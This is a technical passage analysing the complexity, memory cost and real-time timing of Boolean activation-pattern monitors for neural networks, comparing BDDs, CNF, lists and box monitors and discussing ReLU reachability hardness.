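### A small radius keeps the search small

The hardness proof needs a radius that grows with the formula, whereas the 2018 experiments used radii of at most 3. For a fixed radius, a program can try every pattern within distance r of b and evaluate the formula on each. The number of candidates is

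1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 + …

with one term for each distance from 0 to r. For 40 neurons and radius 2 this gives the familiar 821. For 84 neurons and radius 3 it gives 1 + 84 + 3,486 + 95,284 = 98,855. The number grows roughly as d^r, which is polynomial in d when r stays fixed. The problem is therefore in P for any fixed radius, even with a CNF formula.

A fixed power can still be large. With 40 neurons and radius 10, there are about 1.2 billion candidates. But if every clause is short, the program can skip most of these candidates. Suppose each clause has at most three variables and b violates one clause. Every accepted pattern must differ from b in at least one of that clause's variables, so the program tries flipping each of them separately and repeats this from each new pattern with the radius reduced by one. At radius 3, this takes at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 evaluations, regardless of the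 number of neurons.

An engineer has little reason to run even this search. The training data is a list of patterns, and both the list and the "or" of partial patterns are easy to search at any radius. The problem becomes hard only if someone converts them into CNF.

### Leaving some bits open

The field of knowledge compilation studies the contrast between storage formats. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) describes the field's strategy as translating a formula once, off-line, into a form that allows fast answers to many later on-line questions. A Boolean monitor uses the same strategy.

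Darwiche and Marquis consider a format suitable for compilation only if it allows a polynomial-time test of clausal entailment. This test decides whether every accepted pattern satisfies a given clause. For example, the clause ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ fails the test exactly when some accepted pattern has neurons 1 and 2 both on.

The membership check is the special case in which the clause mentions every neuron. For example, 111 is the only pattern that violates ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃, so the monitor rejects 111 exactly when every accepted pattern satisfies this clause. A clause with no variables is always false, so every accepted pattern satisfies it only if the monitor accepts no patterns. Testing that clause is the same as testing whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

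Between these extremes, the difficulty comes from the neurons whose values the question leaves open. If there are k of them, a program can evaluate the formula on each of the 2^k possible completions. This takes one evaluation when k = 0 and up to 1.1 trillion when k = 40. For example, asking whether the comfort zone of a 40-neuron layer contains any pattern with neurons 3 and 7 both on leaves 38 neurons open, and this can be hard to answer for a CNF formula. At runtime, the network has already computed every neuron's value, so k is always 0.

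CNF fails Darwiche and Marquis's requirement unless P = NP, while the other three formats in the table meet it. Darwiche and Marquis call a list of complete patterns MODS, and rank MODS and BDDs that share one variable order as the easiest formats to query. In the table, d is the number of neurons and N is the number of patterns in the list.

| Stored as | Is this complete pattern accepted? | Does an accepted pattern have these values for some of the neurons? | Is an accepted pattern within distance r? |
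|---|---|---|---|
| List of complete patterns | At most N comparisons | At most N comparisons | At most N comparisons |
| "Or" of partial patterns | One pass over the formula | One pass over the formula | One pass over the formula |
| BDD | At most d tests | One pass over the nodes | One pass over the nodes |
| CNF, neurons only | One pass over the formula | NP-complete | NP-complete; in P for fixed r |
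| CNF with auxiliary variables | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The BDD entries depend on the rule that no path tests a variable twice. Without it, the minimum-weight path to the end point 1 might treat a neuron as on at one node and off at another, and so match no pattern. Darwiche and Marquis note that decision diagrams without this rule don't qualify as a compilation format unless P = NP.

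Under standard assumptions, no format can both support clausal entailment queries in polynomial time and represent every formula in polynomial size. Darwiche and Marquis therefore regard producing a small compiled form as the main computational bottleneck. For a Boolean monitor, this bottleneck occurs when the diagram is built, before any lookup.

### Questions about the network itself

Hardness results for ReLU networks are well established and also involve neurons that are on or off, but they concern a different problem from the monitor's membership check. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two small networks with the same layout but different weights. The first outputs exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Computing each of these values takes a few multiplications, but finding how much the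 second network's output can differ from the larger input requires reasoning about infinitely many inputs at once.

The standard form of this problem is reachability, which means deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints to an output that satisfies another. If the output constraints describe a dangerous decision, solving the problem shows whether any of the allowed inputs leads to that decision. Katz and colleagues presented a proof in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identified flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

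One flaw concerned membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but an input consists of real numbers, and their argument did not limit how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a certificate with one bit for each ReLU neuron, indicating whether it is on or off. With these bits fixed, every neuron computes either zero or a weighted sum plus a constant. Checking whether a suitable input exists then means solving a linear program, a system of linear constraints, which known algorithms can do in polynomial time.

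This certificate is an activation pattern. In the three-neuron network, whose neurons compute u − 1, v − 1 and u + v − 1, the pattern 101 requires u > 1, v ≤ 1 and u + v > 1, which the input (3, 0) satisfies. No input produces the pattern 110, because it would require u > 1, v > 1 and u + v ≤ 1. The other seven patterns all occur. Checking one pattern is easy, but reachability is difficult because a network with m ReLU neurons has 2^m patterns to try. If m can't exceed a fixed limit, the problem is in P.

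The other flaw was in the hardness proof, which translates a 3-SAT formula into a network. The network accepts any real number as input, so the proof must force each input to be 0 or 1. The original construction allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange's repair uses the fact that ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) is the distance between x and ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.

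For the single clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃, their construction gives a network with one hidden layer of seven ReLU neurons and the output

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

The constraints require each input to lie between 0 and 1 and y to equal 1.5. The three distances add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the last term is zero on such inputs only if the clause is true. The input (1, 0, 1) gives 1.5. The input (0, 0, 1), which makes the clause false, gives 0.5, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0. For a formula with more clauses, the network subtracts one such term per clause, so it can reach the required output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and constants come from a set of three numbers: zero, any one positive number and any one negative number.

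Unlike the lookup, deciding whether any input can produce a given pattern in a late layer is NP-complete. The difficulty arises because a monitor's pattern covers only one layer, which leaves the bits of the earlier layers unknown. The hardness proof adds a second hidden layer to the network above. Two of its neurons compute y − 1.5 and 1.5 − y, which are both off only if y = 1.5. Others compute −xᵢ and xᵢ − 1, which are all off only if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. To pass on each input's value, the first layer gets two extra neurons per input, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), whose difference is xᵢ. Some input turns off the whole second layer exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

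An engineer might ask this question when deciding whether an untested pattern deserves attention. Monitoring doesn't require an answer, because the monitor only receives patterns that actual inputs have produced.

Checking general statements about a network is similarly hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "whenever the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". Deciding whether such a rule holds is co-NP-complete, so deciding whether it fails is NP-complete. The certificate for a failure again records which neurons are on.

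### The other meaning of "Boolean abstraction"

Verification programs often search through these patterns directly. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) present one such program, NeuralSAT, in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It creates a Boolean variable for the on/off state of each hidden neuron. They call this step "Boolean abstraction", which is also the monitoring literature's term for recording a pattern. In NeuralSAT the variables start without values, and the program has to determine whether any combination of values would violate the property under test.

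Their example has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The task is to prove that the output x₅ is never positive when x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. NeuralSAT first computes a rough upper bound of 1 for x₅, which is too loose to prove this. It then checks the case where x₄ is off. The output becomes −x₃ − 1, which is at most −1, so a violation would need x₄ to be on. With x₄ on, NeuralSAT computes that x₃ is at least 0.5, so x₃ must be on too. The output is then 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. Neither case allows a positive output, so the property holds.

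The program had to rule out at most four combinations for two neurons. For 40 neurons there could be 1.1 trillion, although good bounds and clauses learned from failed attempts eliminate many at once. On one challenging benchmark, clause learning and restarts raised the number of problems NeuralSAT could verify by 53%. A monitor for the two-neuron network would only look up the pattern the neurons produce, without searching through combinations. For the input (1, 2), the network computes x₃ = 1.5 and x₄ = 2, so the monitor looks up 11.

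Duong and colleagues get the direction of the reduction wrong, as Henzinger and colleagues did. They write that verification is reducible to satisfiability and conclude that every verification algorithm must take exponential time in the worst case. The error matters little for verification, because satisfiability also reduces to verification, which makes verification NP-hard. No such reduction is available for the membership check, so the same argument fails there. NP-hardness also does not prove that the worst case takes exponential time.

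### What NP-completeness now says about running time

NP-completeness implies that a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP. It does not imply that the problem takes exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) made that stronger claim for 3-SAT, and OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. The refutation no longer depends on long machine-made arguments, because *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

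The new algorithms run in subexponential but not polynomial time. Recht (2026) points out in *Galactus the Devourer* that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would still win a Clay Millennium Prize. P versus NP remains open, so the NP-complete questions above still have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The lookup was in P before the refutation and would remain in P however P versus NP is resolved.

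The refutation does change the theoretical running time of the distance problem. Suppose the stored formula has n variables and at most three variables per clause. A circuit that counts the positions where two n-bit strings differ needs a number of gates proportional to n. Writing the circuit as clauses adds one auxiliary variable per gate, so the distance problem becomes a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is still proportional to n. The new algorithms therefore solve this version of the distance problem in subexponential time, for any radius.

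This brings no gain at the size of a real monitor. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer's memory could hold. For 84 neurons, exhaustive search means checking about 1.9 × 10^25 patterns, compared with the 98,855 candidates within radius 3.

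The subexponential bound doesn't carry over to every NP-complete problem either. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Every NP problem would have a subexponential algorithm only if 3-SAT could be solved in 2^(n^o(1)) time, far below the new bound. The same obstacle probably applies to ReLU reachability, because translating it into 3-SAT requires representing the network's arithmetic bit by bit. The 2018 digit classifier has 3,200 weights between its 80-neuron and 40-neuron layers, and storing one 32-bit product for each would alone take 102,400 Boolean variables.

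## Where the exponential cost falls: building the diagram

A BDD lookup for an 84-neuron layer takes at most 84 tests, even if the diagram has a trillion nodes, because it follows a single path. But a program has to build every node before deployment, and the monitor has to store them all. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory while building a diagram. Recorded patterns alone can't make the diagram grow exponentially, but this can happen when the engineer enlarges the comfort zone, leaves bits open or picks a poor variable order.

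### Recorded patterns alone

Counting the prefixes of the stored patterns, meaning their first few bits, gives an upper limit on the number of nodes. Each prefix of i − 1 bits leads from the root to exactly one place in the diagram. If that place is a node that tests pᵢ, some stored pattern begins with the prefix, because otherwise the prefix would lead to the end point 0. A set of m patterns has at most m different prefixes of each length, so at most m nodes test any one variable, and a diagram for d neurons has at most m × d test nodes. For the set {101, 011}, this limit is six, and the diagram needs four.

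A diagram storing 60,000 MNIST patterns of 40 bits, one per neuron, has at most 2.4 million nodes, which take up 38 MB at 16 bytes per node. For 84 neurons, the limit is about 5 million nodes, or 81 MB. These are upper bounds, not measurements, and a more careful count lowers them. Each node has only two arrows, so the first 16 variables can have at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 32,768 = 65,535 nodes between them. The last three can have at most 254, because only a few different functions of three variables exist. This reduces the limit for 40 neurons to 1.3 million nodes.

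The real diagram is probably smaller still, because many images share a pattern. Cheng and colleagues found in 2018 that about 92% of the MNIST validation images they tested exactly matched a pattern recorded for the predicted class (radius 0), so training images must often share patterns too.

The m × d limit holds for every variable order and grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. If the monitor accepted only recorded patterns, the engineer could calculate a safe memory budget before training the network.

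### What a Hamming radius adds

Enlarging the zone to radius 2 turns each 84-bit pattern into as many as 3,571, compared with 821 for 40 bits.

The prefix argument still works. Every accepted pattern is within distance r of a recorded one, so each of its prefixes is within distance r of a recorded prefix. Adding up the possible prefixes of every length gives a limit of

m × [C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, r + 1)]

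test nodes, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d neurons. For r = 0 this is m × d again. The table applies the formula to 60,000 patterns, with 16 bytes per node.

| Radius | 40 neurons: nodes | Memory | 84 neurons: nodes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million | 38 MB | 5.0 million | 81 MB |
| 1 | 49 million | 787 MB | 214 million | 3.4 GB |
| 2 | 642 million | 10 GB | 5.9 billion | 95 GB |
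| 3 | 6.1 billion | 98 GB | 122 billion | 1.9 TB |

For a fixed radius r, the limit grows polynomially with the number of neurons d, roughly as d^(r+1), which is still steep. At radius 2, going from 40 to 84 neurons multiplies the limit by nine. In the 84-neuron layer, going from radius 1 to radius 2 multiplies it by 28.

The program also creates intermediate diagrams while it enlarges the zone. Each accepts only patterns in the final zone, so the same limit applies to each, although several must be in memory at once. This limit is much better than the general guarantee for combining two BDDs. Bryant's bound on the time for that operation is the product of the two sizes, so two 1,000-node diagrams could produce one with a million nodes.

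The diagram for a single recorded pattern is far smaller than these limits. It only needs to track how many bits of a new pattern have differed so far, from 0 to r, which takes at most r + 1 nodes per variable. For 84 neurons at radius 2, that is at most 252 nodes, compared with the formula's 98,854. The larger numbers are possible only because a zone has many recorded patterns, and a prefix of the new pattern may have a different number of mismatches with each one.

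A larger case also provides indirect evidence. When Cheng and colleagues searched for untested corners in 2022, their MNIST diagram had at least 80 variables, and they excluded everything within Hamming distance 3. The formula's upper limit for such a diagram is 100 billion nodes, or 1.6 TB. They completed the calculation with dd, the Python BDD library that the 2018 monitor also used. They don't report the diagram's size, but it was presumably a small fraction of the limit.

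### Leaving bits open

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* points out that a single pattern with "don't care" bits does not make a BDD grow exponentially. But a robust monitor stores the union of thousands of such patterns, and the BDD for a union can grow exponentially even when the BDD for each pattern is tiny.

Complete patterns avoid this because the patterns that share a prefix form separate groups, and m patterns can form at most m groups. Partial patterns can form overlapping groups, since one prefix may be compatible with the first and third patterns and another with the second and third. Each combination may need its own node, and m partial patterns can have up to 2^m combinations.

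Suppose an engineer records the partial patterns 1––1––, –1––1– and ––1––1 over six neurons, which the diagram tests in the order a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂, b₃. The monitor accepts an input if some aᵢ and its partner bᵢ are both on. After testing the three a's, the diagram must distinguish all eight possible results, because each leaves a different condition on the b's. For example, after 110 the monitor accepts only if b₁ or b₂ is on, and after 011 only if b₂ or b₃ is on. With n pairs, the diagram must distinguish 2ⁿ such conditions, although the engineer recorded only n partial patterns.

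The diagram's size is limited if each partial pattern has few open bits. With m patterns, d neurons and t open bits per pattern, the diagram has at most m × 2^t × d nodes. For 60,000 patterns, 40 neurons and five open bits per pattern, the limit is 77 million nodes, or 1.2 GB. With 20 open bits, it is 2.5 trillion nodes. The number of open bits depends on how large a disturbance the engineer wants the monitor to tolerate, and the engineer can count them before building anything.

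### The order of the variables

The function with n pairs is Bryant's standard example of why variable order matters. If each a comes directly before its partner, in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, the diagram needs only one node per variable. The node for a₁ leads to b₁ if a₁ is on and to a₂ if it is off. The node for b₁ leads to the end point 1 if b₁ is on and to a₂ if it is off. Unless both neurons in the first pair are on, the diagram continues from the same a₂ node, so it needs no extra nodes to record their values.

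If all the a's come before all the b's, the diagram has to carry every a's value forward, so it needs 2ⁿ − 1 nodes for the a's and another 2ⁿ − 1 for the b's.

| Pairs | Neurons | Nodes with partners together | Nodes with all a's first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 2.1 million |
| 42 | 84 | 84 | 8.8 trillion |

Both diagrams represent the same function, but for 84 neurons one would take up about 1.3 kilobytes and the other 141 terabytes.

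A plain set of recorded patterns never needs more than m × d nodes, even with a poor order. The function with 42 pairs accepts far more patterns than any training set could list. A poor order is most dangerous when a short description, such as a union of partial patterns, covers a very large set.

Some functions need an exponentially large BDD in every order. Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of the product of two n-bit integers is one of them. The diagrams for all the output bits of a 16-bit multiplier take 40,563,945 nodes, and each bit added to both numbers multiplies this by about 2.86. At that rate, a 20-bit multiplier, which has 40 input bits, would need about 2.7 billion nodes.

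Nothing suggests that activation patterns behave like multiplication, but some unions of partial patterns also need large diagrams under every variable order. For example, k² neurons can be arranged in a square grid, with one partial pattern for each pair of neighbours that requires both to be on and leaves all other bits open. This takes only 2k(k − 1) partial patterns. Whatever the variable order, the diagram at some point has tested half of the neurons. If one row is then fully tested and another fully untested, every column contains a pair of neighbours with one tested and one untested member. Otherwise, at least half of the rows contain such a pair. Using only every second column or row leaves at least about k/4 of these pairs, none of which touch each other. If all the remaining neurons are off, these pairs act like the pairs in Bryant's example with all the a's first. The diagram therefore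 needs at least about 2^(k/4) nodes.

This guarantee is useless for a layer of realistic size, since 81 neurons give k = 9 and a minimum of about five nodes. It shows only that reordering will not always keep a robust monitor small.

### Finding the best order is NP-hard

NP-hardness does arise in choosing the best variable order for a BDD. *Improving the Variable Ordering of OBDDs Is NP-Complete* (Beate Bollig and Ingo Wegener, 1996) proves that it is NP-complete to decide, given a BDD and a number s, whether some variable order represents the same function with at most s nodes. A BDD with at most s nodes serves as the certificate, because an algorithm can check in polynomial time that two BDDs represent the same function, even if their orders differ.

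Other descriptions of this result look inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues call finding an optimal order NP-complete in their 2023 tutorial, while Bryant called it coNP-complete in 1986. The complexity depends on whether the function is given as a diagram or a formula. With a formula, even deciding whether a single end point is enough means deciding whether the formula has the same value for every assignment, which is coNP-complete. Bollig and Wegener's version applies to a monitor whose diagram already exists.

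*Finding the Optimal Variable Ordering for Binary Decision Diagrams* (Friedman and Supowit, 1987) gives an exact algorithm whose running time is proportional to n² × 3ⁿ for n variables. Ignoring the constant factor, 21 neurons would take 4.6 trillion steps, or about 26 minutes at three billion steps per second. At that speed, 40 neurons would take roughly 200,000 years.

An engineer can use any variable order that gives a diagram small enough to fit in memory, even if it isn't the best order. A common heuristic called sifting moves one variable through every position, keeps the position that gives the smallest diagram, then repeats this with the next variable. Bryant describes heuristic orders as generally satisfactory, but his experience came largely from digital circuits, where a designer often knows which inputs belong together. With trained neurons the engineer doesn't have this information,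 and would have to look for neurons that tend to switch on together in the training data.

All this work happens before deployment. If the heuristic chooses a poor order, the diagram is larger than necessary, but every lookup still gives the right answer within d tests. The NP-completeness of ordering therefore does not support the claim that a lookup is NP-complete.

### Why one team succeeded and the other ran out of memory

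The stop-sign monitor in the 2018 paper covered a single class and only 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. A BDD over 21 variables needs at most 196,605 nodes, or about 3 MB, whatever the training set, radius or variable order. The first 17 variables account for at most 131,071 of these nodes and the last four for at most 65,534. The monitor was certain to fit in memory, so we can't infer from its success whether a diagram for all 84 neurons would fit.

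The practical limit of around 200 variables that Cheng and colleagues gave in the same paper doesn't settle the matter either, because the size of a diagram also depends on the order of its variables. In the example with pairs, 84 variables need 84 nodes in one order and 8.8 trillion in another. A limit on nodes is more informative. Bryant's lecture slides give a practical maximum of 100,000, but at 16 bytes each, that many nodes take up only 1.6 MB, far less than the memory of a current computer.

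Henzinger and colleagues exhausted 8 GB of memory when they tried to monitor all 84 neurons. *Outside the Box* doesn't specify the Hamming radius, the BDD software, the variable order or whether the program tried to improve that order. It also leaves unclear whether the failure occurred on CIFAR-10 or the traffic-sign data, because they used the same network design for both. The README for their published code lists the scripts that reproduce the experiments but doesn't give the radius.

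A finished diagram at radius 0 has at most about 5 million nodes, and 8 GB holds 500 million at 16 bytes per node. Even if a Python program used 500 bytes per node, the diagram would take only 2.5 GB. At radius 0, the failure would therefore have to come from memory wasted during construction.

A program can waste nodes this way if it builds each pattern by adding one variable at a time, starting with the variable at the top of the diagram. Each addition changes the bottom of the chain, so the program has to create the whole chain again. For 84 neurons this produces 1 + 2 + … + 84 = 3,570 nodes, of which only 84 remain in use. Over 60,000 patterns it could produce up to 214 million nodes, although patterns would share many of them. BDD software normally reclaims discarded nodes, and a program that starts with the bottom variable doesn't create them.

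A positive radius is a simpler explanation. At radius 1, the upper limit is also 214 million nodes, which would fill 8 GB at 37 bytes each. At radius 2, the limit is about twelve times as many nodes as 8 GB can hold at 16 bytes each. Real diagrams may be far below these limits, so this doesn't prove that enlargement caused the failure. But running out of memory at 84 neurons is not evidence of exponential growth, because polynomial growth at a small fixed radius could produce the same result.

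The 2022 corner search also makes it unlikely that 84 neurons are too many in themselves, since Cheng and colleagues used at least 168 variables for the 84 neurons of a traffic-sign network. They don't state the computer's memory or the Hamming distance for that network, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. It would be easy to collect the missing evidence by building the monitor for the critics' network at radii 0 to 3, with and without reordering, and recording the number of nodes after each step.

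### Remedies and what they cost

Monitoring fewer neurons is the most reliable way to save memory, as the stop-sign monitor shows, but it makes the monitor more permissive.

An engineer can cover the whole layer by splitting it among several diagrams. Four diagrams of 21 neurons each have at most 786,420 nodes in total, or 13 MB, at any radius. The monitor accepts a pattern only if all four diagrams accept their parts, and a lookup still takes at most 84 tests. However, the monitor no longer checks whether the parts have occurred together. In the three-neuron network, the recorded patterns are 101 and 011. If one diagram stores neuron 1 and another stores neurons 2 and 3, the first accepts 0 and 1 and the second accepts 01 and 11. Together they accept 111, the pattern of the input (2, 2), which the original monitor rejected at radius 0. Storing neurons 1 and 2 in the same diagram would still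 reject it. Splitting also changes what the radius means, because allowing two flipped bits in each of four parts allows up to eight in total.

Another option, which loses no accuracy, is to store only the recorded patterns and have the monitor search for close ones at runtime. The search starts at the root and follows both arrows from each node, but abandons a path once it has disagreed with the observed pattern more than r times. It visits at most C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, r + 1) nodes, the same sum that multiplied the number of recorded patterns in the size limit. Searching therefore adds time to every lookup, instead of the memory that enlarging the zone in advance adds for every recorded pattern.

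The table compares these choices for 60,000 patterns of 84 bits, stored as a single set, with radius 2. All figures are upper limits.

| Storage | Memory | Work per lookup | Same answers as the enlarged BDD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged BDD | 95 GB | 84 tests | Yes |
| Four enlarged BDDs of 21 neurons | 13 MB | 84 tests | No, accepts more |
| BDD of recorded patterns, with search | 81 MB | 98,854 nodes | Yes |
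| List of recorded patterns | 1 MB | 120,000 XORs | Yes |

For a robust monitor, the engineer can store the partial patterns as a list with masks instead of compiling them into a BDD. The function with 42 pairs then takes 42 entries, whatever the variable order. But each lookup has to scan the list, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for counting the patterns that an arbitrary list of overlapping partial patterns covers.

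A monitor can also skip compilation and give the stored formula to a SAT solver. *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Hahn, Stenger and Tentrup, 2019) presents a runtime monitor in two versions, one using BDDs and the other a SAT solver. It checks rules that relate several runs of a program, such as requiring that equal inputs always lead to equal outputs. Each run places constraints on later ones, and the monitor reports a violation when the constraints become unsatisfiable. In the paper's experiments, this approach performed as well overall as RVHyper, an established tool based on automata, and better on one class of rules. Checking satisfiability suits that task because the constraints concern runs that haven't happened yet. In a monitor for a neural network, using a SAT solver would avoid building the diagram but could make each lookup slower.

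## What a real-time deadline requires

Henzinger and colleagues object that the Boolean monitor's "data-dependent" running time makes it unsuitable for real-time use. This objection is separate from their claim about NP-completeness, because a slow lookup is a problem only if it misses the deadline. A search with an exponential worst case can meet a deadline if every instance it receives is small, and even a polynomial-time check can miss one. Whether the objection holds depends on what engineers accept as proof that a program will finish on time.

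### Deadlines and worst cases

In a real-time system, a correct answer that arrives late can count as an error. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, explain the usual division into hard and soft deadlines. A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic, as when a car's electronic brakes respond too late. It is soft if a late answer only lowers the quality of service. For example, a video player showing 40 frames per second has 25 milliseconds to decode each one, and if it takes longer, the viewer sees blocks on the screen.

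Whether a monitor's deadline is hard or soft depends on what the vehicle does with a warning. If the warning triggers emergency braking, the deadline is hard. If it only marks images for developers to examine later, the monitor barely needs a deadline.

For a hard deadline, engineers need the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on the given hardware over all permitted inputs. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues point out in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that no method can find an upper limit for every program, because such a method would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can do. Real-time programmers therefore limit how many times each loop can repeat and how deep any recursion can go. A timing-analysis tool combines these limits with a model of the processor to calculate a safe upper bound on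 the execution time.

The bound also matters to other programs that share the processor. In an example from Lipari and Palopoli, three tasks need 1 unit of processor time in every 4, 2 in every 5 and 2 in every 6. Their total demand is 1/4 + 2/5 + 2/6, or about 98% of the processor's time, and all three meet their deadlines if the processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline. If the first task takes 2 units, demand rises to 123% and all three can miss their deadlines. A slow monitor could delay a car's brake controller in the same way.

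To prevent this, the engineer can give each task a fixed budget of processor time, so that a task that exceeds it delays only itself. The engineer must then decide what happens when the monitor doesn't finish in time. One option Lipari and Palopoli describe is to abort the late task and use a standard output value. For a monitor, the cautious value would be a warning.

### Three meanings of "data-dependent"

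A program's running time may vary from one input to the next. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this as typical of real-time tasks, and it does no harm as long as the longest running time is within the deadline.

Running time may also depend on the training data, for example because a larger training set produces a longer list of patterns. This makes planning harder, but the stored patterns don't change while the vehicle is driving, so the finished monitor's running time can still have a firm limit.

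When the deadline is hard, only the lack of a useful upper limit on running time is enough by itself to rule out a method. The program may have no limit at all, or only one far beyond any deadline, such as 2⁴⁰ steps.

The table applies these distinctions to four ways of checking a pattern, where d is the number of neurons, N the number of stored patterns and k the number of boxes for the predicted class.

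| Check | Does the work vary with the input? | Does the limit depend on the training data? | Most work for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD lookup | Yes, some paths end early | No | d tests |
| Full list scan | No | Yes, through N | N × ⌈d/64⌉ XORs |
| Union of boxes | Yes, it stops at the first box that fits | Only through k, which the engineer can cap | 2dk comparisons |
| General SAT solver | Yes | Yes, through the formula | No useful limit |

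For a BDD lookup, the time per test is harder to predict than the number of tests. Each node contains the memory address of the next, so the processor can't fetch nodes far ahead, and consecutive nodes may be far apart in memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and waits much longer for anything else. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the time a single instruction takes can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the processor's state.

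If every test waits 100 nanoseconds for main memory, a lookup takes about 4 microseconds for 40 neurons and 8.4 microseconds for 84. This assumes the whole diagram fits in main memory, and fetching nodes from a disk would take far longer.

Even this calculation isn't a guarantee, because on some processors the slowest individual steps don't add up to the slowest overall run. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of the Motorola ColdFire 5307, where finding an instruction in the cache can make the whole program slower. The processor then has time to start fetching instructions for a branch that the program doesn't take, and recovering from this takes longer than a cache miss would have. An engineer would need a timing-analysis tool that models such effects, or a simpler processor. Still, the 40-neuron lookup would have to be 25,000 times slower to take 100 milliseconds, the interval between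 frames of a camera that takes ten images per second.

A full list scan is easier to analyse because it reads the patterns in order, so the processor can fetch them in advance. Stopping at the first match shortens most scans but doesn't change the worst-case time.

The box monitor also takes a variable amount of time. Henzinger and colleagues' procedure accepts an input as soon as it finds a box that contains the neuron values, but it can reject one only after checking every box for the predicted class. Warnings therefore tend to take longer than acceptances, and an average over mostly familiar images may understate the time for the unfamiliar ones that the monitor is meant to catch. The monitor never needs more than 2dk comparisons, so this variation doesn't disqualify it. The same reasoning applies to the BDD.

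The only limit on a general SAT solver's running time that follows from its code is exponential in the number of variables. If the formula already fixes every neuron, the solver finds the answer by unit propagation without searching, but the engineer would have to prove that this always happens. If some variables are not fixed, the engineer can stop the solver after a set time and treat an unfinished search as a warning. The monitor then meets its deadline, but it raises a false alarm whenever the solver runs out of time on a familiar input.

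### What the 2019 timings show

In the comparison by Henzinger and colleagues, the Boolean monitor averaged 1.7 milliseconds per image over 10,000 digits and the box monitor 0.2.

In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use the example of a driving system that processes ten images per second to explain why such delays matter. If the network fails to detect an object, the car keeps moving until the monitor reports the error. At 108 km/h, it travels 3 metres between images. It travels about 5 centimetres in the 1.7 milliseconds of an average Boolean check, and about 6 millimetres in the 0.2 milliseconds of an average box check. The network and the rest of the driving software also need part of the 100 milliseconds between images, but both average check times would fit even if only 10 milliseconds remained for the monitor.

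A check can still miss the deadline when the average meets it. If 9,999 images had taken 1.69 milliseconds each and one had taken 102, the total would still have been 17 seconds, but that one check would have taken longer than the interval between frames. The total shows only that at most 170 of the 10,000 Boolean checks took 100 milliseconds or longer, because 170 such checks would account for all 17 seconds. For the boxes, which took 2.1 seconds in total, the limit is 21.

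Publishing the slowest of the 10,000 times would help but would not be enough for a hard deadline. The test covered at most 10,000 of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns. Wilhelm and colleagues note that measurement, which most of industry uses to estimate execution times, generally underestimates the worst case. A laptop running Linux also behaves differently from a vehicle's computer.

The averages suggest that the Boolean monitor spent most of its time on work other than the lookup, such as preparing the query or running the surrounding software. A 2.2 GHz processor completes about 3.7 million clock cycles in 1.7 milliseconds. Divided among 40 tests, that is more than 90,000 cycles per test, while even a fetch from main memory usually takes only a few hundred. An engineer could probably remove much of this overhead without changing the stored patterns.

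### Measurements closer to the hardware

Nobody appears to have published timings for a BDD pattern monitor on embedded hardware. The closest measurement is for TERMon, which Sateesan and Dushku implemented on a PYNQ-Z2, a small development board with configurable circuits. At 100 MHz, TERMon's two-cycle decision would take 20 nanoseconds. They chose hardware partly because a separate circuit always takes the same time to respond, whereas a heavily loaded computer can delay a software monitor.

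This result doesn't automatically carry over to a large set of activation patterns. TERMon's ten patterns have only 1,600 positions in total, while checking 60,000 MNIST patterns of 40 bits the same way would involve 2.4 million. Sateesan and Dushku mention that hardware for this kind of parallel matching has known difficulties with large sets of patterns.

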